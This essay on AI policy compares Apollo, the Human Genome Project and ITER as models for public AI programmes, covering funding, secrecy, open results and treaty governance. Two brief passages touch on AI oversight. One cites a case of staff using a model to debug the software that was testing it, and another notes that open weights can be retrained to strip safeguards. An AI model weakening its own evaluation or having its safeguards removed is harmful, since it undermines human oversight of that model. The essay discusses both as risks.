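# Apollo, the Human Genome Project, ITER and Airbus as models for AI

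## Why AI debates borrow from big science, and the case for Apollo

Big science is research or engineering so large that it needs government money, many institutions and central coordination. People arguing about how governments should build or govern advanced artificial intelligence often cite past big science projects, most commonly the Manhattan Project and CERN. The Manhattan Project was the secret American programme, run by the Army between 1942 and 1946, that built the first atomic bombs. CERN, founded in 1954, is the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Its member states share the cost of accelerators that few of them could afford alone, and its physicists publish what they find.

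In AI debates, "Manhattan Project" usually means a state-led national race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most intellectual work. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that fear of a Chinese effort would lead Washington to call for such a project around 2026 or 2027. "CERN for AI" usually means a civilian project in which many countries pool money and talent. Both phrases leave much undecided. Miles Brundage favours a CERN for AI in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, but lists several open questions: which countries would join, whether a government agency or a non-profit would run it, whether it would absorb private AI companies or work beside them, and how its results would be sold. Supporters of a CERN for AI could therefore want very different institutions.

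An analogy with a big science project can be used to predict how an AI project would go, justify starting one, or design one. Historians are suspicious of the second use. In *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* (2019), Martin and Halina warned that people who cite the Manhattan Project or Apollo "borrow the authority" of a famous success, whether or not the resemblance justifies it. Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* and partly defended such analogies, arguing that even a poor match can show what will fail or make an ambitious proposal possible to discuss. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, compared AI with four earlier technologies and found that none was a perfect fit.

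Five questions help compare these projects. Who pays, and what does each payer get back? Who may know what the project is doing? Who gets the results? Did the work finish on schedule? Did rivalry between nations drive the project, or did the project reduce that rivalry? The questions apply here to Apollo, and later to the Human Genome Project (open data release), the ITER fusion reactor (an international treaty project) and Airbus (European industrial policy).

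### Apollo's goal, money and workforce

In April 1961, just after the Soviet Union put the first human into space, President Kennedy asked whether the United States had "a chance of beating the Soviets" to the Moon. According to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, NASA had been considering a crewed landing since 1959 and could quickly answer yes. In May, Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely by the end of the decade. Apollo 11 did it in July 1969. Five more landings followed, the last in December 1972.

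The price is harder to pin down than the date. Stine (2009), in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*, a study for Congress, gave NASA's figure of $19.4 billion, while NASA had told Congress in 1973 that the total was $25.4 billion. Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, went back to the agency's annual budget submissions and traced most of the gap to accounting: the lower figures leave out the launch sites, the salaries of government staff and the tracking network. With those included Dreier's total is $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Apollo11Space's *How Much Did The Apollo Program Cost?* reprints the yearly amounts, in the money of the time:

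| Fiscal year | $ billion | Fiscal year | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 0.06 | 1967 | 3.38 |
| 1961 | 0.30 | 1968 | 3.01 |
| 1962 | 0.88 | 1969 | 2.45 |
| 1963 | 2.00 | 1970 | 1.93 |
| 1964 | 3.17 | 1971 | 1.11 |
| 1965 | 3.20 | 1972 | 0.78 |
| 1966 | 3.33 | 1973 | 0.18 |

Adjusted for inflation, Apollo spending peaked in 1966, three years before the first landing. Stine calculates that Apollo accounted for 2.2 percent of federal spending and 0.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) that year. Stine used an older data series that Dreier tells readers not to use, but Dreier's 1966 figure also works out to about 0.4 percent of GDP.

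Most of NASA's money in the 1960s went to companies. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, drawn from an official NASA history, puts contracts at 80 to 90 percent of the agency's budget. NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 in 1960 to 36,000 in 1966. The contractors' workforce on Apollo grew from 36,500 to 376,700 in five years, reaching roughly ten people for each NASA employee. The government set the specifications, bought the hardware and flew it.

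Apollo also did this in public. Kennedy warned Congress of "very heavy costs" before asking for the money, and NASA then defended its budget there every year. NASA's founding law of 1958 required the agency to spread information about its work as widely as practicable. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the Secretary of War discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what Stine describes as essentially a blank check. American taxpayers paid for all of Apollo, so there was no cost-sharing to negotiate.

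### Chessen and Martell's argument

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Five months later, *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) replied with the best-developed case for Apollo. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at the research organisation RAND, and Craig Martell was the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They accept that AGI is vital to national security but object to using the Manhattan Project as the model.

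They start with public trust, arguing that people take up a technology when they understand its risks and think the benefits are larger. Their example of a technology that lost this trust is nuclear power. By their count it has killed 11 people in the United States in 70 years, yet its association with the bomb and the fear of radiation turned the public against it. A secret, military AGI programme would invite the same suspicion and concentrate power in a few hands, which they consider a poor fit with democracy.

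Their second reason concerns China, which might beat the United States in a contest to build the most data centres and power stations. China plans to build 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and is expanding its power generation five times as fast as the United States. American export controls limit China's access to advanced chips, but it can install older ones in larger numbers. Naming an AI project after the Manhattan Project could also set off a militarised race that the US government would rather avoid.

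But the argument depends on how AGI differs from the atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a single product with a single use, while Chessen and Martell expect AGI to be a general-purpose technology, valuable in countless fields. They reject the idea of a "wonder weapon" that brings victory just by existing. They follow the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who holds that a country's technological power depends mainly on how widely it spreads an invention through its economy. They also think that trying to keep the knowledge secret would probably fail, because it has been spreading around the world since 2017, when researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

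So they want a civilian programme with seven aims. It would teach people to use AI and help small businesses adopt it, through something like the agricultural extension offices that bring new methods to American farmers. It would fund research on safety and security, technical approaches that companies neglect, and public uses such as health care and education. It would build a national data infrastructure and expand energy supply, including nuclear fission. The last aim is diplomacy with China to keep the competition from escalating. Apollo is their precedent for the programme's public side. NASA brought lessons about space into schools and paid for scholarships, one of which helped Martell's mother earn a mathematics degree in 1962.

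The Manhattan Project and Apollo each consumed about 0.4 percent of GDP in their peak years. Chessen and Martell mistakenly give this as the annual share throughout, equal to $100 billion today. Dreier, in *Project Apollo 1960 - 1973*, calculates that a programme taking the same share of the economy as Apollo would have cost $655 billion in 2020. Over fourteen years, that is about $47 billion a year, or 0.2 percent of a $21 trillion economy. The Manhattan Project also averaged 0.2 percent, costing $2.2 billion out of roughly $1 trillion of American output over its five years. The error doesn't weaken the case for a civilian programme, but a budget based on it would be about twice Apollo's average share of GDP.

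### A race with a finish line

Apollo is weak evidence that a civilian programme calms a rivalry. It was civilian and public, but it was a race from the first memo. An Apollo and a Soviet Soyuz spacecraft flew a joint mission in 1975, after the Americans had won and the landings had stopped. Apollo does support the narrower point that two hostile powers can compete over something peaceful. But neither side needed the Moon for its defence, whereas Chessen and Martell themselves say that AGI will be critical to national security, so a rival has less reason to be relaxed about losing the race to build it.

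Apollo also had a clear goal, and anyone with a television could see when it had been met. Stine's study compares it with a programme that had no such goal, the federal energy research that followed the oil shocks of the 1970s. In 2008 dollars, the government spent $118 billion on energy technology over 35 years, against $98 billion on Apollo by the lower estimate. Observers have generally judged the energy effort less successful. Stine points to its conflicting goals, which included commercial viability and environmental protection, and to its customers, who were private buyers free to decline the product, whereas NASA was buying for itself.

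Of those two cases, energy research looks much closer to Chessen and Martell's seven aims. Spreading AI through a country's small businesses, for example, has no clear end point. AGI would not provide one either, since, as Martin and Halina point out, researchers disagree about how they would know they had it, whereas everyone at the Manhattan Project knew the bomb worked after the first test explosion. Martin and Halina suggest the electrical grid as a better comparison because it began in private hands, grew piecemeal and needed regulation before it could work at scale. Chessen and Martell want something close to that. They use Apollo to justify their proposal but take much of its design from the extension office.

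Their plan leaves secrecy less settled than the contrast with the Manhattan Project suggests. They expect the most expensive models to become "critical national assets" that need protection from theft. A thief can steal a trained model by copying a file, which was not possible with a Saturn V rocket. Apollo therefore offers little guidance on how a programme can be open to the public and still protect its work from spies.

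### Public money then, private money now

The largest difference is who pays. In 2019, Martin and Halina counted money among the ways AI was unlike the Manhattan Project, because no AI effort came near that scale. Companies have since spent far more. Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm, estimates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could together spend around $650 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, as reported in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026). That is about twice the cost of the entire Apollo programme. Apollo's annual spending peaked at roughly $42 billion in today's money, according to Dreier's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (2026).

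Single companies now operate on this scale too. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed about $895 billion in future infrastructure commitments in a stock-market filing of November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $895 Billion in Infrastructure Commitments Run Through 2045* (2026). That is nearly three times what Apollo cost after inflation, but the commitments run to 2045 and Apollo lasted fourteen years, so yearly amounts are a fairer comparison. An amended filing of 10 November raised the total to $900.9 billion, with $451.6 billion due before the end of 2030 and $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). The commitments for those twelve months exceed what Apollo spent in its most expensive year, also after inflation.

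The comparison is less lopsided when spending is measured as a share of GDP. *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) puts 0.4 percent of American GDP, Apollo's peak share, at about $122 billion, well above Anthropic's bill for the year. The four technology companies' $650 billion is around 2 percent of GDP, five times Apollo's peak share. Unlike Apollo's budget, much of this money buys capacity to serve paying customers.

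Private spending on this scale limits what an Apollo-sized budget could do for AI. In the 1960s the state was the only buyer of Moon rockets, so it set the specifications and the pace. A government that put 0.4 percent of GDP into AI today would add less than a fifth to what four companies are already spending. It could gain more influence by taking control of private computing power, which would be close to the Manhattan Project model. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times the computing power it would otherwise have. Or the government could fund what companies neglect, the option for which Chessen and Martell argue most persuasively: safety research, alternatives to the dominant technical approach, and help for small firms. These are worth funding, but most do not need an Apollo-sized budget.

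### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November 2025 President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which combines federal scientific data, the national laboratories' supercomputers and automated experimental facilities in one platform for research with AI. According to *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025), the administration called it the largest consolidation of federal scientific resources since Apollo and also likened it to the Manhattan Project. Chessen and Martell had presented Apollo and the Manhattan Project as opposite choices, but the administration used both to convey size and urgency.

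Li's reaction is informative because Li is not neutral, and directs an institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state-backed think tank in Beijing. The order is about science and names no rival country, yet Li reads it as plainly aimed at China. Li is only one reader, and the Manhattan comparison can't have helped, but the reaction counts against the hope that presenting the mission as peaceful science will be enough to reassure Beijing. Li's practical doubts are familiar ones about big science: the administration was cutting federal research funds while announcing the mission, the computing needs power that parts of the American grid lack, and laboratories, universities and companies would all have to share data they prefer to keep.

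### Staged testing, and Challenger as the warning

Apollo also serves as a model for testing. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation*, a 2026 forum post, argues that AI developers should copy the programme's sequence of trials. Apollo 7 tested the command module in Earth orbit, and Apollo 8 took it around the Moon. Apollo 9 tested the lunar lander near Earth, and Apollo 10 rehearsed everything except the touchdown. Review boards could halt progress, and contractors were not the only judges of whether their systems worked. After a launch-pad fire killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA flew no crew for twenty months while it redesigned the spacecraft.

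*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* then turns to the Space Shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals on the booster rockets had eroded on earlier flights. Since none of those flights had failed, managers came to treat the erosion as acceptable, and they overruled the engineers who objected to the launch. The sociologist Diane Vaughan named this pattern the normalisation of deviance. The post's main example of the same pattern in AI is Anthropic's disclosure, in February 2026, that its staff, under time pressure, had used the model Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was testing it.

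The post oversimplifies the history. NASA sent Apollo 8 to the Moon before the Earth-orbit test that was supposed to come first, because the lander was late, yet the post claims that NASA skipped no step and never redefined a milestone under schedule pressure. The post also claims that the Soviets pressed on after their failures, but they launched no cosmonaut for eighteen months after the Soyuz 1 pilot died in April 1967, so pausing does not explain why NASA won.

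NASA ran both Apollo and the Shuttle, so a good testing tradition did not protect the agency once managers were under pressure to launch. The better lesson is that Apollo could afford to stop flying crews because Congress kept paying. In 1967, with its crews grounded, the program spent $3.38 billion, the most of any year in the budget record. An AI company that stopped for twenty months would lose customers to its competitors and still owe for its data centres. The post's strongest proposals would take the decision to stop away from the company. An independent body would have the authority to halt a model's progress, and the law would require at least sixty business days for outside testing, which would delay every competitor equally.

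## The Human Genome Project and the case for open results

Apollo let the public follow its work, and the Human Genome Project (HGP) went further by giving its results away. Between 1990 and 2003, laboratories in six countries worked out the order of the three billion chemical letters in human DNA and posted the sequence online for anyone to use. Two writers on AI, Lilian Coral and Martin Goodson, have proposed the HGP as the model for a publicly funded AI project that would share its results in the same way.

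### Six countries, two main funders

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Department of Energy launched the project in 1990. They planned to spend about $200 million a year and finish in 2005. Britain, France, Germany and Japan took part through their own sequencing programmes, and China joined in 1999. The countries had no treaty or common fund. Each country's funders paid their own laboratories, which announced in advance which stretches of DNA they would sequence so that nobody repeated the work. From 1997 a laboratory could claim only about three times as much DNA as it had released the year before.

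Power was less evenly spread than this suggests. *The Bermuda Triangle* (Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan, 2018), a history of the project's data-sharing rules, reports that the NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, together paid for 90 percent of the human sequencing. The laboratories published a draft in February 2001 and completed the reference sequence in 2003, two years early. By then the US government had spent $3.8 billion, before adjusting for inflation.

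### The Bermuda Principles

Human geneticists in the early 1990s often kept their data to themselves. Teams were racing to find the genes behind diseases such as cystic fibrosis, and the winner could publish first and perhaps take out a patent. From 1992 the American funders required HGP laboratories to release their data within six months.

In February 1996 the Wellcome Trust brought about 50 scientists and administrators to a hotel in Bermuda. John Sulston of the Sanger Centre in England and Robert Waterston of Washington University in St. Louis proposed a much stricter rule for releasing data, taken from their work on the genome of a nematode worm. Laboratories would automatically release every assembled stretch of more than 1,000 letters, preferably each day, and would send finished sequence to the public databases at once. Sulston wrote the terms on a whiteboard, and the participants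 voted by a show of hands. They did so as individuals, since most had no authority to commit a government.

The reasons for releasing data online each day were largely practical. Laboratories could check the quality of one another's data and see who was falling behind, which one American official later called "punishment by public humiliation". Daily release also kept the largest centres from mining their own data before anyone else saw it.

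The Human Genome Project's daily data releases also worked against patents, because an inventor cannot patent what is already public. Companies were applying for patents on fragments of genes whose function nobody knew, and daily release made such fragments unpatentable. A researcher who later discovered what a gene did could still seek a patent on a use for it, and many did, including some in the project's own laboratories.

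Some scientists objected. Maynard Olson, a geneticist who favoured open data, boycotted the meeting because he thought a laboratory needed more than 24 hours to check that its machines were working properly. Craig Venter, who ran a non-profit sequencing institute, and a colleague argued in the journal *Science* that scientists should be cautious about releasing unreviewed data.

Governments complained instead that daily release threatened even patents on real discoveries in many countries outside the United States. American law gave inventors a year after publication to file for a patent, but those countries gave them no such period. Germany had promised a group of its drug and chemical companies three months of privileged access to the data. In March 1997 the heads of the two American programmes wrote to the German research ministry that keeping the restrictions would mean Germany was not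 really part of the HGP. The ministry lifted them for its sequencing laboratories by early 1998. Also in March 1997, Japan received a similar letter, and its funding agency then let its scientists comply without changing the written rules. China had to accept daily release before it could join.

By 1998 the Wellcome Trust and the NIH had made rapid release a condition of their grants. The other funders mostly made exceptions to their own policies or did not enforce them. In practice, some centres were releasing data only every three months in 1997. Maxson Jones and colleagues conclude that daily release was partly an aspiration and that it lasted because its supporters applied it flexibly.

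The scientists at Bermuda did not persuade every government, but they had the support of two funders who could exclude a laboratory from the most important project in its field. AI companies do not depend on public grants, so a government that wanted them to make a similar agreement to share would need another means of pressure, such as access to computing power or the law.

### The race with Celera

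In May 1998 Venter announced a company, later called Celera Genomics, that would sequence the human genome in three years and at much lower cost. The HGP first mapped the genome and then sequenced it piece by piece. Celera would skip the maps, break the whole genome into random fragments and use computers to fit them together. It planned to sell subscriptions to its database, patent a limited number of genes and release its sequence every three months. When HGP leaders complained about the delay, Venter replied that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never", according to *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity*.

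The House of Representatives held a hearing that June on whether the public project was still needed. Francis Collins, who led the NIH's part of it, pointed out that Celera could break its promise to release data whenever its shareholders changed their minds. The HGP kept its funding, and its leaders concentrated the sequencing in five large centres, bought the same new machines as Celera, and moved the finishing date from 2005 to 2003. The two sides agreed to call the race a tie in 2000 and published their drafts in the same week of February 2001.

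Celera built its version of the genome partly from the HGP's public data but charged researchers to use its own database. *Moving beyond Bermuda* (Cook-Deegan and McGuire, 2017) calls the company a free rider for this reason. An open AI project would have the same problem on a larger scale, since rival states as well as companies could build on whatever it released.

Celera's restrictions also created a natural experiment. The company held intellectual property rights over the genes it had sequenced first, for up to two years, until the HGP sequenced them again and made them public. The economist Heidi Williams compared research on those genes with research on genes that had been public from the start. *The economic impact of open science*, a review of 27 studies, summarises her result as a 20 to 30 percent reduction in later scientific work and product development due to Celera's restrictions.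 This is the best evidence from the HGP for the benefits of openness, because it compares open genes with restricted ones.

### Two proposals for AI

Lilian Coral argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2024 for an AI project modeled on the Human Genome Project. Coral thinks that comparing AI with nuclear weapons has encouraged countries to stockpile resources and compete for supremacy, and that governments have focused on reducing risks when they should also be building something useful. In Coral's plan, the United States would lead and pay for much of the effort. Universities, national laboratories and companies would do the work with like-minded institutions in rich and poor countries.

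The project's main product would be an open, public language model that civic institutions could use and help maintain. At a meeting like the one in Bermuda, governments and companies would agree on rules for releasing new models, keeping them open and limiting harm. A fixed share of the budget would go to ethics, as in the HGP.

Martin Goodson, a data scientist who runs an AI company, had made a more combative version of the argument to the European Commission the year before. In *An AI for humanity* (2023), published by the Royal Statistical Society's data science magazine, he compares OpenAI with Celera, as a company that shared its work at first and then stopped. He wants an international public project to build open models that are better than the commercial ones. He thinks Britain's plan to test other people's models was like reducing the HGP to checking Celera's data for errors.

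Both writers simplify the history. Coral calls Celera's programme "complementary", but Celera was a rival whose arrival nearly led to the HGP losing its funding, although the competition did speed up the public project. Coral also says governments agreed to the Bermuda Principles, but the people who voted for them were mostly scientists and officials acting for themselves. Goodson presents daily release as a response to Celera, but it came two years before the company existed. According to Maxson Jones and colleagues, the HGP's leaders emphasised it much more once they needed to show Congress how they differed from a private competitor.

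The Human Genome Project first gave 3 percent of its budget to a programme on ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI), and raised the share to 5 percent in 1992. On the planned budget, this was an increase from about $6 million a year to $10 million. ELSI funded research on questions such as genetic discrimination, but it had no power to stop the sequencing. An AI project that copied it would therefore get well-funded advice but still need someone with the authority to act on it.

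### The 141-to-1 return

Coral also cites a return of $141 for every dollar the government invested in the HGP. The figure comes from Battelle (2011), a research institute in Ohio, which estimated that the project generated $796 billion in economic output between 1988 and 2010. The foundation of Life Technologies, a biotechnology company, commissioned the study, as Gitlin notes in a summary for the NIH's genome institute.

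Battelle used an input-output model, which traces how spending in one industry creates sales and wages in others. It counted the HGP's own spending, later federal research and the sales of the whole genomics industry, along with the further spending that all of these set off. But it divided the total by the cost of the HGP alone. The ratio changes a great deal with the choice of cost:

| Economic output counted | Federal spending counted | Return per dollar |
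|---|---|---|
| $796 billion, 1988–2010 | HGP only, $3.8 billion unadjusted | about $209 |
| $796 billion, 1988–2010 | HGP only, $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars | about $141 |
| $965 billion, 1988–2012 | HGP and related research, $14.5 billion | about $67 |

The adjusted cost in the second row comes from Drake's *What is the Human Genome Worth?*, and the totals in the last row come from an update published by the advocacy group United for Medical Research (2013). Even the lowest ratio attributes all of the industry's later activity to federal money, including activity that private investors would have funded anyway. The economist Julia Lane called the update's numbers "ridiculous", The Scientist reported. An input-output model also measures economic activity, so a dollar spent on a useless drug trial counts as much as one spent on a cure. The figure shows that a large industry grew up around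 genomics, but a government can't use it to predict the results of a public AI model.

### A sequence and a working model

Coral concedes that AI has no "neat endpoint" comparable to a finished genome. The HGP's participants could define theirs as a sequence with very few gaps and no more than one error in 10,000 letters. Celera was sequencing the same genome, so it lost exclusive control of a gene as soon as the public laboratories released that gene's sequence. A public AI project that caught up with the best private model would soon face a better one and have to keep spending to match it. The HGP's entire federal cost of $5.6 billion in 2010 dollars is about one percent of what four technology companies could spend on AI infrastructure in 2026. This is a serious problem for Goodson, who wants to surpass the commercial models, whereas Coral's civic model could be useful without being the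 best.

An AI project would also release a different kind of product. A DNA sequence is information, and turning it into a drug or a diagnostic test takes years of laboratory work. The nearest equivalent in AI is open weights, which means publishing a model's trained parameters so that anyone can download and run it. People can use a downloaded model immediately, and they can retrain it to remove safeguards. Its developer can't recall the copies. Nobody can recall a published sequence either, but in 1996 the worst that most people feared from a bad release was wasted research. The Sanger Centre could put unfinished data online with a warning that it might contain errors. Daily release in AI would mean publishing a model during training, before anyone had tested what it could do. Olson's objection that a laboratory needs time to check its work is much stronger for AI.

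Genomics became less open when studies began collecting DNA from large numbers of people and linking it to their medical records. The HGP had sequenced a few reference samples from people who had consented, and its scientists assumed that nobody could trace the results to a person. Cook-Deegan and McGuire explain that researchers can no longer fully anonymize the newer data, so a single rule like Bermuda's is not enough. "A commons is not a free-for-all," they write. It needs rules, monitoring, and penalties for people who break the rules. dbGaP, the NIH database that links genes to health, now gives individual records only to researchers whose applications a committee has approved.

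Those controls have a drawback. Twenty years after the HGP posted its first assembled genome, scientists in *The broken promise that undermines human genome research* (Powell, 2021) describe their struggle to keep genomic information free.

### The cryptography findings of December 2026

A recent case shows how full openness could be risky in AI. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government, and they said there was no immediate threat to the public. They restricted access to the findings and did not publish their methods. The remedy is moving to newer encryption standards that the weaknesses do not affect, and both companies expect to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027.

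A rule like Bermuda's would have put the methods online within a day, months before most systems were ready. Open weights would also have left little point in keeping the methods secret, because anyone could have downloaded the model that found them and had it search again.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser had argued for a middle course the day before. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that researchers must be careful about disclosing weaknesses in systems people use, particularly when defenders need time to respond. But she warns against slowing the research itself, because nobody can assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Cryptographers trust a system after it has survived years of open attack. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has an interest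 in demand for stronger cryptography, but the argument is standard in her field and the companies cite it in their statement.

Supporters of an HGP for AI can reply that openness comes in degrees. Five days before the joint statement, Anthropic had published other AI-assisted findings about lattice cryptography, a basis for some of the newer standards. By Goldwasser's account, the attack they described would need a quantum computer of astronomical power to threaten the systems now in use. Anthropic therefore published one result and withheld another within a week. A public AI project could also treat its results differently according to risk. It could publish its safety research and training data at once, release a model's weights after outside testing, and let approved researchers study a more dangerous model under supervision.

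This is a good reply, and it fits the later history of genomics better than the principles written on the whiteboard in Bermuda do. It also requires someone to decide what is too dangerous to publish. In December 2026 two companies made that decision in consultation with the US government, and their statement mentions no other government. An international project would have to agree in advance which members to tell about such a finding and how soon. The HGP never faced that question, because every member could see the data as soon as it was online.

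## ITER and the problems of building by treaty

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are building it under a treaty they signed in 2006 for an initial term of 35 years, whereas the countries behind the Human Genome Project never signed one. Magnets will hold a gas of heavy hydrogen inside a ring-shaped steel vessel at about 150 million degrees, which is hot enough for the nuclei to fuse and release energy, as nuclei do in the Sun. The target is to produce at least ten times as much power from fusion as goes into heating the gas. ITER will not supply electricity, but its members hope to use what they learn to build power stations later.

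Most writers on AI mention ITER only in passing, either as a warning about delay or as proof that rivals can build something together. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) examines a treaty project in much more depth, but it is about a satellite network. Both views of ITER are partly right, and the details matter to anyone drafting a treaty for AI.

### From Geneva to seven members

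Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev's meeting in Geneva on 19–21 November 1985 gave the project its decisive political push, according to ITER (2025). Diplomacy was part of its purpose from the start. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Principles for International Large-Scale Science* lists ITER among projects that governments used to improve relations, and warns that such projects are harder to manage when diplomacy becomes a primary aim.

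Engineers from several countries then produced a detailed design under the International Atomic Energy Agency. In June 2005 China, the European Union, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed on the French site, and India joined six months later. They signed the treaty in November 2006, 21 years after the summit, and began construction in 2010. The EU counts as one member. Britain dropped out after Brexit, and Switzerland returned in January 2026 through the EU's fusion agency.

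### Paying in parts

Europe covers 45.6 percent of the construction cost and the other six members cover 9.1 percent each. According to ITER, members provide about nine-tenths of this in kind, as finished components, systems or buildings instead of cash. They agreed in advance which parts each would supply and how much each part would count toward its share. For every part, the central ITER Organization writes the specifications and signs an arrangement with the supplying member's domestic agency, a national body with its own staff and budget. The agency hires a company, usually at home, and the company ships the part to France for the central staff to install.

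The members divided the work very finely. *Progress of ITER and Its Importance for Fusion Development* (Barabaschi, 2025), by the current director-general, describes how nine suppliers in six member territories made the niobium-tin wire for the magnets with the strongest fields. At the peak they made 100 tonnes a year, compared with earlier world output of about 15 tonnes. For the divertor, the part of the vessel that takes the most intense heat, Japan makes the outer targets, Europe the inner ones and Russia the domes, and a Chinese group assembles them.

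This is an expensive way to buy a reactor, but it trains an industry in every member country. The *Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) also lets a member keep the rights to its inventions but requires it to give the others a free licence for publicly funded fusion research. ITER must publish its scientific results, though only after a reasonable time for patent applications, a delay that the Bermuda Principles removed. A member paying 9.1 percent therefore gets access to all of the results.

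### Who can give an order

The director-general has to assemble one machine from parts that seven separate agencies buy. Bernard Bigot, who took the job in 2015, used the vacuum vessel to illustrate the problem in *Pull together for fusion*. Europe was to make seven of the vessel's nine sectors and South Korea the other two. The manufacturers used different techniques and allowed different margins of error, and each had to prove its methods separately. Any change to one part affected others, so the central staff, the agencies and the suppliers argued over the design and who should pay. Bigot wrote that this had already cost tens of millions of euros.

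NASA also bought most of Apollo from outside suppliers, but it controlled the money and could rewrite a contract. ITER's domestic agencies are legally independent of the director-general. The ITER Council, which represents the members' governments, must be unanimous to appoint a director-general, set the total budget or change the cost shares. On most other matters it seeks consensus and, if that fails, decides by votes weighted by contribution. Moving a component from one member to another also requires the consent of the members concerned.

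A 2013 management review called ITER's decision-making "ill-defined and poorly implemented". The reviewers also found its leadership weak and lacking in urgency, as Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported. At the time, each member supplied a deputy director-general who ran a large department while representing a government.

Bigot accepted the job on the condition that he have authority over the whole project. He set up joint teams to settle technical problems and a board where the central managers and the agency heads met at least monthly. He also asked for a reserve fund that he could spend without a new negotiation, and thought it naive that ITER had never had one. The American Academy credits his reforms with winning back the support of governments, including cash from the United States.

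The delays continued. Inspectors later found vessel sectors whose edges were the wrong shape for welding, and corrosion cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. Barabaschi's team had to rebuild the edges and replace the pipes. A single country building the first reactor of this size could have made the same mistakes, so it would be wrong to blame the treaty for all the lost time.

### Dates and costs

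When the members signed in 2006, they expected construction to cost €5 billion over ten years and the machine to start in 2016, according to CORDIS's *ITER parties sign agreement*. The later schedules were:

| Schedule | First operation | Experiments with deuterium-tritium fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Before July 2010 | 2018 | 2026 |
| July 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 |
| 2016 | 2025 | about 2035 |
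| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 |

The dates in the first two rows come from World Nuclear News' *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project*. The 2016 dates come from Research Professional News' *Fusion and medicines projects downplay auditors' concerns* (2018), which gives 2035 as the expected end of construction. The 2024 dates come from The Fusion Report's *Is ITER Even Relevant Anymore?* (2026). The first-operation column makes the latest delay look longer than it is. The 2016 plan aimed for a symbolic first plasma as early as possible, as Becoulet explains in slides on the project, whereas the 2024 plan begins with a useful research phase. The start of the fuel experiments is a fairer measure of the delay, and it has slipped by about 13 years.

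Nobody has a reliable total for ITER's cost, partly because members pay their own manufacturers. The American Academy reports an older estimate of $22 billion from ITER and one of up to $65 billion from the US Department of Energy. *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026) reports that EU auditors put Europe's contribution alone at €25.8 billion in October 2025, up €4.2 billion. That is about five times the 2006 estimate for all of construction, although the two figures may not cover the same items and are not adjusted for inflation.

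Recent work has gone better. In July 2026, World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) reported that ITER had installed the sixth of the vessel's nine modules almost six months early. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reported that the seventh followed on 25–26 November and that the last two are due by the second quarter of 2027.

Money may now be the greater problem. The Council has approved the project's spending plan only until the end of 2028. In August 2026 Renouveau & Démocratie, a union for EU staff, citing internal messages, wrote that the Council had told ITER at a meeting to plan for a shortfall of about €170 million a year, a fifth of its income (*Staff reductions decided at the ITER Organization (IO) in July 2026*, 2026). The union also wrote that managers would cut 6 to 8 percent of posts and postpone work on about twenty systems.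 It was fighting the job cuts, and ITER's press release on the same meeting (ITER, 2026) reported strong progress and did not mention a shortfall.

If the union is right, the treaty has committed the members to their shares but has not made them pay on time. According to the American Academy, the United States can rarely guarantee its payments to any international project, because Congress approves science budgets year by year. An AI project with American funding would have the same weakness.

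### Russia's seat

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the EU suspended Russia from its main research programmes and CERN ended Russia's observer status, but Russia remains a full member of ITER. Its science minister toured the ITER site in July 2026 (ITER, 2026), a month after ITER signed a new cooperation agreement with the Kurchatov Institute, a Russian nuclear research centre.

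Russia remains in ITER partly because the other members have no legal power to expel it, although a country can choose to leave (Andersen 2026, *Därför fortsätter samarbetet mellan ryska och europeiska forskare*). The head of Russia's ITER agency made the same point to reporters (TASS, *Nobody can expel Russia from ITER, expert clarifies*). Adding an expulsion clause would be difficult because every party, including Russia, would have to ratify it. Russia also supplies a large magnet, the divertor domes and some of the microwave generators that heat the gas, and replacing them would take time and money.

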